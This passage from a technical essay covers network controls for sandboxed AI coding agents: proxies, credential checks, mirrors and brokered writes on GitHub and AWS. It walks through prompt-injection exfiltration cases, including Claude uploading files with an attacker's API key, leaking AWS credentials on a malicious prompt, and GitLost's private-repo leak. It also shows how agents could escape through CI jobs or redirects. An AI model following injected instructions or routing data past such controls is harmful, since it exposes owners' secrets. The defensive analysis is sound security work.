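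Haulos had issued the token through a GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions, and had limited it to the same two repositories as the proxy's rules, so Claude's first explanation, that the token covered the whole organisation, was wrong. The leak happened despite this limit because GitHub lets any authenticated user, including an app, create issues in any public repository, and airutorg/website was public. The agent could also have written to a public repository owned by the attacker.

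A token's scope therefore determines only the access it adds to what GitHub already gives every logged-in user. That baseline access is reasonable for human users, who should be able to report bugs in other people's projects, but it means an agent under prompt injection could send data to any public repository.

GitHub's command-line tool, gh, relies on GraphQL for routine work such as listing pull requests and checking CI results, so Haulos couldn't block GraphQL outright. In version 0.24.0, he added two controls to the proxy instead.

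One control checks node IDs, the identifiers that GitHub's GraphQL API uses for repositories, issues and other objects. The proxy refuses a request if an ID points to a repository outside the set allowed for the token. By default that set comes from the app's installation, but the operator can narrow it in Airut's settings. This control is available only for GitHub App credentials.

The other control is an allowlist of GraphQL operations, much like OpenShell's. An operator can use it to block all issue creation, which is useful if an allowed repository is public, because anyone could read an issue created there.

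| Control on the GraphQL API | Create an issue in an allowed repository | Create an issue in another public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every POST request | allowed | allowed |
| Allow createIssue by name | allowed | allowed |
| Leave createIssue off the list | refused | refused |
| Check node IDs | allowed | refused |

An agent that has to create issues needs the last row. NVIDIA's policy corresponds to the second row, so it would not stop the leak that Claude found in Airut either.

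Haulos is wary of his own fix. An operation allowlist works for any GraphQL service, but the check on node IDs works only for GitHub and must be updated when GitHub's API changes. Each such special case takes time to write and maintain. It also adds code to the program that enforces the policy, and a bug in that code may let an attacker through. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a different approach used in its Agentic Workflows, where a component called Safe Outputs handles the writes instead of the agent.

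Haulos also doubts that most operators need to worry about this leak. He expects many to accept some risk in return for useful agents, and he thinks issues in public repositories are probably not their biggest security gap. That seems fair for operators who still allow all of github.com, but an open GraphQL endpoint undoes much of the work of those who have already written path rules.

### Redirects to addresses without an owner

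A path rule can also fail on ordinary downloads. The URL of a GitHub release file, such as an installer, includes the owner and repository names, but GitHub redirects the client to a storage URL that doesn't include them.

GreatFire (2023), a service that tests whether web addresses are reachable from mainland China, recorded one of these storage addresses. The address's path consists of a generic label for release files, a number and a long identifier. Its query string holds a signature that authorises the download.

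The build breaks if the operator allows the first address but not the storage host. Eclipse Foundation's *Jenkins job fails for downloads from a GitHub URL* records a similar failure, in which the build reached github.com and received the redirect, but the build machine couldn't look up objects.githubusercontent.com.

The storage host can also change. *fix(github): avoid auth on release asset downloads* (risu729, 2026) lists three hosts for release files, including the newer release-assets.githubusercontent.com. The Python block in NVIDIA's policy names only objects.githubusercontent.com, so it would refuse a download that GitHub sent to the newer host.

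Most operators therefore allow the storage hosts as a whole, as GitHub does in Copilot's recommended list. The agent can then download any release file for which it has a signed address. An attacker could put such an address in an issue, and the agent could download the file without going through github.com, where the path rule would have blocked the request. The main danger is that the agent downloads and runs a malicious program, which can then try to send data out.

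A proxy that decrypts both requests could close this gap by remembering the redirect:

1. The client requests a release file from github.com, and the proxy checks the owner and repository against its rules.
2. GitHub replies with a redirect, and the proxy stores the exact new address as a temporary exception for that sandbox.
3. The client requests that address with GET, and the proxy allows it because of the exception.
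4. The proxy deletes the exception after a short time and refuses all other requests to the storage host.

The exception has to last long enough for a client to retry a failed download or fetch a large file in pieces. The proxy should also accept redirects only to storage hosts the operator has approved in advance. Otherwise, an attacker who could create a redirect on any allowed site could use it to reach their own server. Browsers relaxed their path checks after redirects because of a privacy concern, but that concern doesn't apply here because this proxy receives both addresses anyway.

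In a simpler design, the proxy follows the redirect itself and returns the file, so the client never contacts the storage host. Cloudsmith, a package hosting company, offers a similar service that fetches release files from GitHub and serves them from an internal address.

ghp, a proxy that controls agents' access to GitHub, makes its decision before any redirect happens. It recognises the path of a release download and reads the owner and repository from it. The operator can have it refuse all such downloads or send the client to an internal mirror, with exceptions for particular organisations or repositories. This works only if the network also stops the agent from contacting the storage hosts directly with an address from elsewhere. It also covers just one kind of download, because ghp's release rules don't apply to source archives, and its developers would have to update the pattern if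 GitHub changed the form of its addresses.

### CI jobs as a second environment

A push to the owner's repository can pass every check described so far and still lead to a leak. Many projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, to build and test each new commit. These jobs run on machines outside the agent's sandbox and egress proxy.

Haulos calls this a potent escape route. If the agent can add a workflow (a repository file that defines CI jobs) or influence an existing one, it can run code of its choice with unrestricted network access. The job may also have access to the repository's secrets, which the agent never held. An attacker whose injected text can't get data past the proxy could instead have the agent commit code that sends the data from the CI machine.

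Path rules can't prevent this, because a harmful push may differ from a harmless one only in the pack that git uploads. A proxy could unpack it and refuse any change to the workflow files, but an existing workflow may run the project's tests or build scripts, and changing those is a normal part of the agent's job.

The control therefore has to be in the CI system. Airut's *Sandboxed Claude Code over email and Slack* describes a component for GitHub Actions that runs build and test commands in a sandbox with the same kind of network limits as the agent's. An operator without such a tool can require a person to review the agent's changes before any job runs on them, and can withhold secrets from jobs on the agent's branches. Jobs that publish releases or deploy the software need both secrets and network access, so they should run only on code that a person has reviewed.

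## Checking whose credential a request carries

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to steal files from the sandbox where Claude ran code on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of approved domains. Anthropic called this setting "Package managers only", but the first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, the host of its own API. To steal files through that host, an attacker only had to put their own API key in the injected text.

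*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates the flaw. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude saves the user's last conversation to a file and uses the attacker's key to upload it to the Files API, which stores documents for later use with Claude. The file then appears in the attacker's account. According to the API's documentation, one upload could hold up to 30 MB, and the attacker could repeat it. Sending 30 MB in the URLs of GET requests, with 1,500 characters of data in each, would take about 26,700 requests.

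Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. On 30 October, the company confirmed that such flaws were in scope and attributed the closure to a problem with its process.

The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. By default, Cowork allowed outbound traffic only to certain domains, to protect users against this kind of theft (Willison, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, 14 January 2026). PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the release, showed that the same upload worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a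 document with hidden instructions. Claude then sent a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to send customer records by the same route. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

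### Anthropic's repair

An upload to the user's own account and an upload to the attacker's have the same host, method and path but different API keys. A path rule could have blocked the Files API, but it would also have blocked legitimate uploads, and an attacker's key would still have worked for the rest of the API.

Anthropic described its repair in May 2026, in the same account that calls an allowlist entry a capability grant. On api.anthropic.com, that grant included uploading files to any Anthropic account. The repaired version of Cowork handles a request to the API as follows:

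1. The virtual machine has a token for the current session, with reduced permissions. The user's main credentials stay in the keychain of the computer outside.
2. A program in the machine sends a request to api.anthropic.com, and a proxy inside the machine intercepts it.
3. The proxy checks the credential and rejects the request unless it carries the machine's own session token.
4. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since the sandbox's controls can't see a connection that a server makes.

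Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check alone. The attacker's key is valid, and the attacker's own programs might upload files with it at any time. A request from Cowork looks the same to the server as one from any other API client. Only software close to the agent can detect that the request began in another person's session.

The same reasoning applies to a proxy just outside the virtual machine, which would also know where each request came from. It would be harder to tamper with, too. A proxy inside the machine runs beside the code it controls, and an attacker who took full control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

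Anthropic's allowlist proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through. Anthropic draws a different lesson, that custom software is often the weakest part of a system, because the standard isolation tools held and its own proxy failed.

### Rejecting foreign credentials

Any proxy that terminates TLS can apply the same idea to other services. For each host, the operator tells it which credential to expect, and the proxy looks for anything else. Existing systems treat a foreign credential in different ways:

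- Cowork's proxy refuses the whole request, so nothing leaves the sandbox.
- Airut's proxy, as Haulos describes it, drops the credential that doesn't match. If the rest of the request goes out, its safety depends on the service rejecting writes without a credential.
- OpenShell replaces it on calls to a language model. NVIDIA (2026) explains that its router strips whatever credential the agent supplied and adds the real key. An upload meant for the attacker would then arrive in the owner's account.

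If the agent needs to write to a host, refusing requests that carry a stranger's key is usually the best choice. Refusal keeps the data inside and leaves a clear log entry. That entry is worth an alert because an agent rarely has an innocent reason to use such a key.

On github.com, this control usually handles all four requests correctly. The fetch from the owner's repository and the push to it carry the owner's token. The agent can fetch the stranger's public repository with that token or with none. The push to the attacker's repository normally needs a token from the attacker, so the proxy refuses the push.

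The proxy has to check every place where the service accepts a credential. Anthropic's API takes keys in the x-api-key header, many services use the standard Authorization header, and some accept a key in the URL or the request body. If a request contains two credentials, the server may use the one the proxy didn't check, so the proxy should refuse the request or remove every credential except the expected one.

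The operator can't list short-lived tokens in advance. Docker Hub, for example, issues a token through auth.docker.io only when the client asks for one. The proxy can check which account the client uses at that host, remember the token that comes back, and accept only that token at the registry. If it accepted any well-formed token, an attacker could obtain one elsewhere and supply it in the injected text.

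### Credential injection

Rejecting foreign credentials doesn't stop an agent from leaking the owner's secrets. During a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside server, and Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect.

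Credential injection removes the secret from the sandbox. A proxy outside holds the real value and adds it to approved requests. Claude Code offers this for commands in its local sandbox under the name "masking". Anthropic describes the process for an environment variable such as a GitHub token:

1. The user marks the variable for masking and lists the hosts that may receive the real value, in a setting called injectHosts.
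2. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the token, with a new one for each session.
3. A command puts the placeholder in a request, just as it would the real token.
4. The proxy checks the destination against the domain allowlist, then terminates TLS and finds the placeholder.
5. If the destination is one of the permitted hosts, the proxy substitutes the real token and forwards the request.

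An agent that prints the variable, writes it to a log or sends it to a host outside the injectHosts list reveals only the placeholder. If the user forgets to turn on TLS termination, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the real credential isn't exposed.

Leaving out the list of hosts is more dangerous, because the proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real credential in requests to every domain on the allowlist. If the allowlist includes a wildcard for a cloud provider, an attacker can rent a machine there, have the agent send it the placeholder, and receive the real credential. A user should therefore name the hosts for every masked credential, even when the allowlist is short.

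A masking entry sets where the proxy may send a secret, so Claude Code ignores masking entries in a repository's own settings files. Otherwise, someone who could change the repository could choose where the secret goes. Users can also mask only the secret in a credential file by giving a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file readable and issues a warning. Anthropic recommends blocking the file when it may contain a secret that the pattern would miss. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks masked files altogether, so tools that log in with them stop working in the sandbox.

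AWS needs a different procedure, because its clients don't send their secret key. They use it to compute a signature over the contents of the request, and AWS checks the signature with its own copy of the key. Replacing a string in the request would leave a signature made with the placeholder. The proxy has to do the following instead:

1. Claude Code masks the access key ID, which AWS requests show openly, and the secret key together.
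2. The client signs its request with the placeholder secret.
3. The proxy recognises the placeholder for the access key ID and finds the real pair.
4. It computes a new signature with the real secret and forwards the request.

If the user masks only the secret key, the proxy can't recognise the request, and AWS rejects the signature. The proxy also can't recompute the signature on some kinds of request, including pre-signed URLs.

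OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also advises developers to keep third-party credentials with a broker outside the agent's environment. One key has to stay inside because the program that runs the agent's tools needs it to connect. OpenAI limits that key to connecting environments, so a thief couldn't use it for anything else in the API.

Credential injection by itself would not have stopped the Files API attack. A request with the attacker's key contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace, so the proxy forwards it unchanged. Anthropic confirms this for AWS, where masking doesn't affect requests signed with other credentials. In a separate guide to deploying agents securely, Anthropic recommends injection but warns that the agent can still send data to any allowed domain.

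A credential injector stops an attacker's key if it overwrites whatever credential the client supplied, as OpenShell's router does. If it only fills in a missing credential, the attacker's key stays in place. Product descriptions often call both behaviors "injection", so an operator should test which one a product uses by sending a request with a valid key from a second account.

### The git proxy of Claude Code on the web

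The cloud version of Claude Code combines injection with a check on the credential and another on the destination. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a custom proxy handles all of the agent's git traffic. A push goes through these steps:

1. The git client in the virtual machine logs in to the proxy with a scoped credential made for this purpose. The user's GitHub token stays outside.
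2. The proxy verifies the scoped credential.
3. It inspects the git request to see which branch the push would change, and refuses any branch except the session's current one.
4. It attaches the user's real GitHub token and sends the request to GitHub.

A proxy can read the target without unpacking the commits, because the list of branches comes before the compressed data. An attacker's GitHub token would fail at step 2, because it isn't the credential the proxy expects. A push to another repository would fail at step 3, even with the right credential. A stolen scoped credential would be of little use away from the proxy.

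The proxy can't reject every GitHub API token it didn't issue, because Anthropic lets users set their own GitHub token in a cloud environment, and scripts use that token directly. An attacker's token should still do little harm, because API requests can reach only the repositories attached to the session. Anyone building a similar proxy would also have to decide how to handle gists, which belong to an account rather than a repository.

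These checks apply only to GitHub. An attacker can still supply a key for other shared services on the Trusted list, such as Honeycomb, Datadog and Amazon's cloud. Each service needs its own credential check or needs to be removed from the list.

| Control | Keeps the owner's secret out of the sandbox | Stops an attacker's own key | Stops the owner's credential from writing to the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
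| Domain allowlist | no | no | no |
| Injection that replaces placeholders | yes | no | no |
| Injection that overwrites every credential | yes | yes | no |
| Rejection of foreign credentials | no | yes | no |
| Git proxy of Claude Code on the web | yes | yes, for git | yes, for pushes outside the session's branch |

### Headers that name the permitted tenant

A proxy usually can't determine from a token's text which company the token belongs to. The platform can look this up, but it has no record of which companies the sandbox should be able to use. Several platforms let the operator's proxy supply that information in a header. Companies mostly use these headers to stop employees from logging in to personal accounts at work, but the headers work equally well against an agent with an attacker's key.

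Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a credential check for enterprise customers and organisations that use its API. The operator's proxy terminates TLS and adds a header listing the permitted organisations. Anthropic's server then finds the organisation that the API key or login belongs to and returns a 403 error if it isn't on the list. This would have blocked the upload to the attacker's account. The server can make the check here because the proxy's header indicates whose network the request came from.

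The proxy must overwrite the header, because code in the sandbox could send its own copy naming the attacker's organisation. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers Claude for Government, warns that a proxy that only appends its header appears to work, since ordinary traffic still goes through. In the test it gives for this mistake, the operator sets the proxy to permit an organisation they don't own, then has a client send the header with their real one. A 403 error means the proxy's value replaced the client's. A 400 error means both values reached the server, and a successful request means the client's value took effect.

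A request without the header is unrestricted, so the operator must also block every route that avoids the proxy. The hosts that a header covers differ between services. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows a similar header for ChatGPT workspaces on chatgpt.com and its subdomains. That entry doesn't cover api.openai.com, which hosts OpenAI's API, so an operator shouldn't assume that the header restricts API keys.

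GitHub's header became generally available in September 2025, according to GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025). It works only for companies with Enterprise Managed Users, which are GitHub accounts that the company creates and controls. The company can assign these accounts' roles through its own identity provider, according to GitHub's *Enterprise Managed Users*. The header at first named one enterprise, but GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) announced in October that it could name up to 20.

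The operator adds the header to requests for github.com, api.github.com and the subdomains of githubcopilot.com. GitHub documents what it covers:

| Traffic | Effect of the header |
|---|---|
| Website, REST and GraphQL requests with an outside account | blocked |
| Git over HTTPS with an outside account | blocked |
| Anonymous reads of public repositories | allowed |
| GitHub App installation tokens used on outside organisations | writes blocked, reads allowed |
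| Git over SSH | not covered; block port 22 and ssh.github.com |
| Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments | not covered; block github.dev |
| GitHub Pages, which hosts users' websites | not covered |
| CI runners | not covered; they need network controls of their own |

For an agent that uses git over HTTPS, the header handles the four requests well. The owner's managed account can fetch from and push to the owner's repository, anyone can read the stranger's public repository, and GitHub refuses a push with the attacker's token. The operator doesn't have to list valid tokens in the proxy, so new ones work immediately. But the header permits every account in the enterprise, so it is less strict than checking for a session token that only one agent holds.

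GitHub says githubusercontent.com hosts don't need the restriction because they only provide data, but CamoLeak's image requests carried private data to camo.githubusercontent.com. The header would not have stopped those requests, because it blocks logins by outside accounts and the requests needed no login.

### Organisation conditions on AWS

AWS can compare organisations without the customer decrypting traffic. The agent must run in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's private network inside AWS. The operator creates a VPC endpoint, which connects that network to a service such as S3, and attaches a policy to the endpoint. AWS applies this policy to each request through the endpoint, in addition to the usual account and bucket permissions.

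The two condition keys that matter most here are aws:PrincipalOrgID, which identifies the organisation of whoever signed the request, and aws:ResourceOrgID, which identifies the organisation that owns the bucket or other resource. A company can require either or both to match its own. The table shows the result if the policy allows only requests that meet the condition, assuming other permissions allow them.

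| Request to S3 through the endpoint | Signer must belong to the company | Bucket must belong to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's key, owner's bucket | allowed | allowed |
| Attacker's key, attacker's bucket | refused | refused |
| No key, attacker's bucket open to anonymous uploads | refused | refused |
| Owner's key, attacker's bucket open to any AWS user | allowed (error) | refused |
| Owner's key, download from a stranger's public bucket | allowed | refused (error if the task needs it) |

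The fourth row shows why to check the bucket as well as the signer. An attacker can let other people's AWS accounts write to their own bucket, and the agent can then leak data to it with its owner's valid key. The owner can also prevent this by limiting the key's permissions to named buckets.

Checking the bucket can block downloads that builds need, since builds often download from buckets that belong to other companies or to AWS. The operator can list these buckets as exceptions, for downloads only. A broader exception for all downloads would be easier to maintain, but it could let a secret reach an attacker through a bucket's access logs.

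A new VPC endpoint normally has a policy that allows everything, so the operator gains nothing until they replace it. The policy also has no effect on traffic that takes another route out of the VPC, or on traffic from an agent on a developer's laptop unless the company routes it through the endpoint. Some AWS services don't support these policies or conditions.

### Writes that a credential check misses

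Some services accept data without any credential, such as public web forms, sites for posting text and storage buckets that their owners have opened to everyone. A proxy that only blocks foreign credentials lets these requests through. The operator can instead require the expected credential on every write and still allow anonymous reads. The proxy then has to recognise writes, which is hard to do with method and path rules for git and GraphQL. On a host where the agent never needs to write, blocking all writes is simpler.

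The owner of a storage account can create a pre-signed URL, which lets anyone who has it perform one operation on one object for a limited time without logging in. An attacker can create one that permits an upload to their own bucket and include it in the injected text. The agent's request then has no key in its headers, so a proxy that checks only headers will treat it as anonymous.

A presigned S3 URL usually includes the signer's access key ID, which a proxy can compare with the owner's. AWS also treats the signer as the caller when it evaluates an endpoint policy, so either of the conditions above would refuse the attacker's URL. But a proxy that rejected every URL with a foreign signature would also block legitimate downloads such as GitHub's release files, whose signed storage URLs never carry the user's own signature. A workable rule is to accept foreign signatures for downloads from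 approved storage hosts and refuse them for uploads.

The hardest case is a write made with the owner's own credential, because it passes every check the proxy makes. Airut rejected foreign tokens, but Claude could still use its valid token to open an issue in a public repository outside the permitted set. The Nx attackers likewise used their victims' GitHub credentials to publish stolen data.

Managed accounts close much of this gap on GitHub because they can't create public content or collaborate outside their enterprise. An agent using a managed account can't open an issue in a stranger's repository, even with a valid token. The same restriction makes these accounts unsuitable for open-source work. GitHub suggests exempting users who contribute to open-source projects with personal accounts, for example by giving them a separate network where the proxy doesn't add the header. An agent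 on that network would instead need rules based on the repository and operation.

A platform's own agent can also misuse legitimate access. In July 2026, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that researchers at the security company Noma had got GitHub Agentic Workflows to leak the contents of private repositories. They hid instructions in an issue on an organisation's public repository and waited for the workflow's agent to read it. The attacker needed no credentials, so a check for foreign credentials would not have stopped the attack.

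## Avoiding the shared host: mirrors, offline phases and brokered writes

An agent with no route to github.com can't push to an attacker's repository there, whichever credential it uses, so the operator doesn't need rules for that host's paths, operations or keys. But the agent still needs packages, source code and a way to publish its results, so something outside the sandbox has to provide them.

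### Package mirrors

A package mirror is a private server that supplies packages from a public registry. The operator puts the mirror on the agent's allowlist and leaves the registry off, so only the mirror contacts the registry.

Many mirrors are pull-through caches, which collect packages as clients request them. Distribution's *Registry as a pull through cache*, the documentation for an open-source container registry, describes how this works for Docker images:

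1. A client requests an image from the mirror.
2. If the mirror has no copy, it downloads the image from Docker Hub, stores it and passes it to the client.
3. The mirror answers later requests from its own copy. If the client requests a tag, a label that can move to a newer image, the mirror first checks whether Docker Hub has a newer version.
4. The mirror periodically deletes old content and downloads it again when a client next asks for it.

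Docker Hub and npm each use the same hostname for installing and publishing. A caching mirror separates the two because it responds to an install request by making its own download, but makes no corresponding upload for a publish request. The agent can't use an attacker's token to publish through the mirror, since the request ends there. Container Registry's *Proxy Cache Projects*, from a hosted registry service, limits such caches to pulling images, and Pulp's *pull through caching*, for a self-hosted package server, describes its pull-through repositories as read-only.

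The same software can often host a company's own packages too, and it accepts uploads of them. Uploading there is much less dangerous than uploading to a public registry, but the agent should still have only read access.

If a mirror logs in to Docker Hub with a company account, anyone who can use the mirror can also download every private image that account can read. Distribution's documentation warns operators to add authentication in this case. For an agent, it is simpler to give the mirror an account with no private images.

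Mirrors help only with the content they copy. Docker's mirror setting works only for Docker Hub, so images from ghcr.io need a different mirroring method. A build that clones a dependency from github.com needs a git mirror, such as an internal server that copies chosen repositories and has git-receive-pack disabled.

### Package names that reach the registry

When a cache has no copy of a package, it sends the package's name to the registry. An agent under prompt injection could therefore leak a secret by requesting a package with the secret in its name. On most registries, only the operator would see that name, but a registry that shows its tenants what clients request would reveal it to them too.

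Go modules are riskier because, as Ghosh points out, the public Go module proxy fetches a module from whatever host appears in the module's path. An agent can request a path containing an attacker's domain and some stolen data, and the proxy will send the data to the attacker's server. A private mirror has the same weakness if it forwards requests for unknown modules to the public proxy or fetches those modules itself.

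The operator can prevent this by approving packages in advance. Distribution suggests a simple form of this for a well-defined set of images, in which somebody downloads them by hand and pushes them to a private registry. Some caches can enforce a similar restriction:

- In Quay, a container registry from Red Hat, anonymous users can pull an image through the cache only if the cache already holds it. If the agent has no account, somebody else must pull each image first.
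- Red Hat also lets an administrator restrict a cache to one namespace of the upstream registry, which usually means one tenant.
- Pulp accepts lists of repositories to include and exclude. Its sample include pattern has a wildcard on each side of a word, so an attacker could match it by putting that word in a repository's name.

Some requests still reach the upstream registry after approval. Harbor, an open-source registry, sends Docker Hub a HEAD request to check whether a cached image has changed, according to its *Configure Proxy Cache*. The image name in that request can't contain a secret if the operator approved it, but the agent's choice among approved images could still convey a little information. An operator can prevent this by disconnecting the mirror from the internet, since Harbor serves its cached copy when it can't reach the upstream registry.

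When a person has to approve packages in advance, an agent that needs a new library has to wait. Approval also doesn't make a package safe. If someone had approved one of the malicious Nx versions, a mirror would have served it like any other package.

### Installing first, then disconnecting

Codex cloud installs dependencies with full internet access, then by default starts the agent offline. No language model reads outside text during setup, so injected instructions have no model to influence. By the time the agent could read those instructions, it can't send any of the four requests.

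This arrangement gives little protection against a malicious package. Installing a package can run code from it, and in Codex cloud that code has unrestricted internet access. The code may also be able to read the project's source code and the configured secrets, which Codex removes only after setup, before the agent starts. Operators can reduce the risk by installing from a mirror and withholding any secret that setup doesn't need.

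The agent can also affect a later setup phase. If it adds a dependency to the project's manifest and someone starts the next task from that branch, the setup script may install the dependency with full internet access. A person should review changes to manifests and setup scripts before anyone reuses them.

An offline phase suits tasks whose inputs the user knows beforehand, such as fixing a failing test, reorganising code or writing documentation from the source. A dependency upgrade fails unless setup has already downloaded the new version. Tests that call an outside service and searches for current documentation also fail.

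Users can prepare for some of these cases by downloading extra packages, but they can't always predict which library an agent will choose. If they turn on internet access for the agent instead, they again have to rely on filtering by domain and method.

The agent's finished work also has to leave the sandbox. If somebody publishes its changes without checking them, they can expose private data even though the agent never had a network connection.

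### Writes that a separate job performs

In a brokered write, the agent describes the change it wants, and a trusted program outside the sandbox checks the request and carries it out. GitHub Agentic Workflows, released as a public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026), uses this design for changes on GitHub. The agent reads GitHub through a read-only tool server and has no token with write access.

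GitHub's *Safe Outputs* calls the permitted operations "safe outputs". For a pull request, they work as follows, according to that reference and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*:

1. The agent commits its changes locally and requests a pull request through a tool, which records the request without contacting GitHub's write API.
2. After the agent finishes, the system exports its commits as a patch.
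3. A separate job checks the request and patch for threats.
4. If they pass, a job with write permission applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

Haulos takes this design as a sign that GitHub itself has concluded that agents shouldn't hold GitHub tokens.

The workflow's author chooses which operations the agent may request. Each has limits, many of which the author can change:

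| Output or check | Default |
|---|---|
| New issues | 1 per run, with up to 10 text attachments of 1 MB each |
| Comments | 1 per run |
| Pull requests | 1 per run, with changes to at most 100 files |
| Size of a patch | 4,096 KB |
| Links in text | addresses outside an approved list of domains removed |
| Dependency manifests, agent instructions and files under .github/ | changes refused |
| CI on a new pull request | not started automatically |

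The last two defaults limit the escape through CI jobs and the risk of a changed manifest. An author who overrides them takes on those risks again. The broker is also still changing, so authors should set important limits explicitly. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was a working draft at version 1.29.8 in October 2026, and the documentation for pull requests still gives an older patch limit of 1,024 KB.

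GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the check in step 3. By default, a language model examines the requested outputs and patch for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. The job blocks every write if it finds a threat or fails to finish. Authors can add other tools, such as a secret scanner, or turn detection off.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that the detection model runs separately from the agent and has no write permission. This limits the harm if an attacker deceives the model, but the model still reads text that the attacker may have influenced. It may also approve private source code that contains no recognisable secret.

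### What a permitted write can still carry

The limits on number and size mainly help against spam and mass changes. But a single comment can easily hold an access token, and one patch at the default limit can hold about 4 MB of source code. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the GitLost attack, in which private repository data leaked through a public comment that the workflow was permitted to post.

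A stricter broker would compare what the agent has read with who can read the destination. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, describes a model of this kind. Each agent and each destination has a set of secrecy tags. Reading from a private repository requires the agent to have that repository's tag, and the agent may write to a destination only if

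S(agent) ⊆ S(destination)

where S is the set of secrecy tags. A public issue has no tags, so an agent allowed to read a private repository couldn't write there. The rule would also block a legitimate public summary of private work, unless something trusted could remove the tag first.

GitHub's system labels and tracks private data in this way but doesn't yet enforce the rule. It does enforce a related integrity rule, which hides content written by less trusted authors from the agent. This makes prompt injection harder, but GitHub Next states that it can't prevent leaks between repositories. The workflow's author can prevent these leaks more directly by giving an agent that comments in public read access only to public repositories.

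The destination needs a limit too. An author can fix the target repository, list several, or use a wildcard that lets the agent name any repository. If the author uses the wildcard and the token works on other repositories, an injected instruction could make the broker open an issue in an attacker's public repository.

Human review can prevent a leak only if it happens before publication. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that Copilot cloud agent puts its changes on a separate branch and leaves a person to decide whether to create a pull request. This protects the main branch from bad code, but on a public repository anyone can read the separate branch once the agent has pushed it, so a reviewer who finds a secret there may be too late.

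### Tracekit Box

GitHub's broker works only on GitHub's build service. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, published in October 2026, applies the idea to a virtual machine on an operator's own computer. That computer, the host, copies the project into the virtual machine without the .git directory or recognised credential files, so the agent can read the code without access to github.com. The virtual machine has no network card. Commands, connections and file changes all pass through channels that the host controls. A program there, called a signer, approves or refuses each one and signs a record of the decision.

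When the job ends, the agent's work comes back in these steps:

1. Box saves a patch of everything the agent changed in its workspace.
2. It parses the patch strictly and refuses it if git would interpret it differently.
3. The signer decides on each file. Sensitive files, including CI workflows and git settings, also need the operator's explicit consent.
4. Box checks that nobody has changed the operator's copy in the meantime, then writes the approved files.

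If the signer rejects any file, Box writes none of them. But Box has no rollback, so a disk error partway through writing can leave only some of the changes in place.

Ghosh also gives an example GitHub Actions workflow with three jobs. The first runs the agent inside Box with access to a model key. The second runs the code the agent wrote, without any secrets. The third has the token that can write to GitHub but runs no code from the repository. If the agent has planted malicious code in a test, that code can't read either credential.

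In a test run on 26 October 2026, all 13 end-to-end checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the machine. The checks covered an ordinary package install, a blocked connection to an unlisted host, a blocked attempt to misuse a credential and the return of a patch. Ghosh also ran 15 fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs. The tests found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real secret to the wrong site.

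These results show that the mechanisms work in representative cases. Ghosh didn't measure how much Box slows an agent down and hasn't yet tested it against a capable agent trying to get out.

Box filters connections only by host, and its optional GitHub preset includes github.com. An operator who turns on the preset lets the agent send data to github.com without going through the patch process.

### The four requests without github.com

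The first three designs in the table leave github.com off the agent's allowlist. The inspecting proxy allows the host but applies rules to each repository and git operation.

| Request | Read-only git mirror | Offline phase | Brokered write | Inspecting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch from the owner's repository | allowed if the mirror has it | during setup only | needs a separate way to read | allowed |
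| Push to the owner's repository | refused (error) | refused (error) | performed by a trusted job | allowed |
| Fetch from a stranger's repository | allowed if the mirror has it | during setup only | needs a separate way to read | allowed |
| Push to an attacker's repository | refused | refused | refused | refused |

An operator can combine mirrors, offline phases and brokered writes, since none of them handles all four requests alone. A setup phase copies in the owner's project and the stranger's library, the agent works offline, and a broker pushes the result to the owner's repository. A mirror can supply approved packages that the agent needs later.

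This combination fails if the operator leaves github.com on the agent's allowlist, because the agent could push directly and bypass the broker's checks. The same applies to GitHub Agentic Workflows, where a proxy normally filters the agent's own web traffic by domain.

An inspecting proxy is better for iterative work, because the agent can push a change, read the CI results and push a correction in the same session. GitHub's broker doesn't perform any writes until the agent has finished. But the operator has to keep the proxy's rules up to date as platforms change. For a routine task with known dependencies and one pull request at the end, the agent rarely needs direct access to GitHub.

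## What an inspecting proxy costs to run

A proxy must decrypt a request before it can apply a rule about the method, path or credential. Every program in the sandbox must therefore accept the proxy in place of the real server, and somebody has to deal with the programs that won't.

### Certificates

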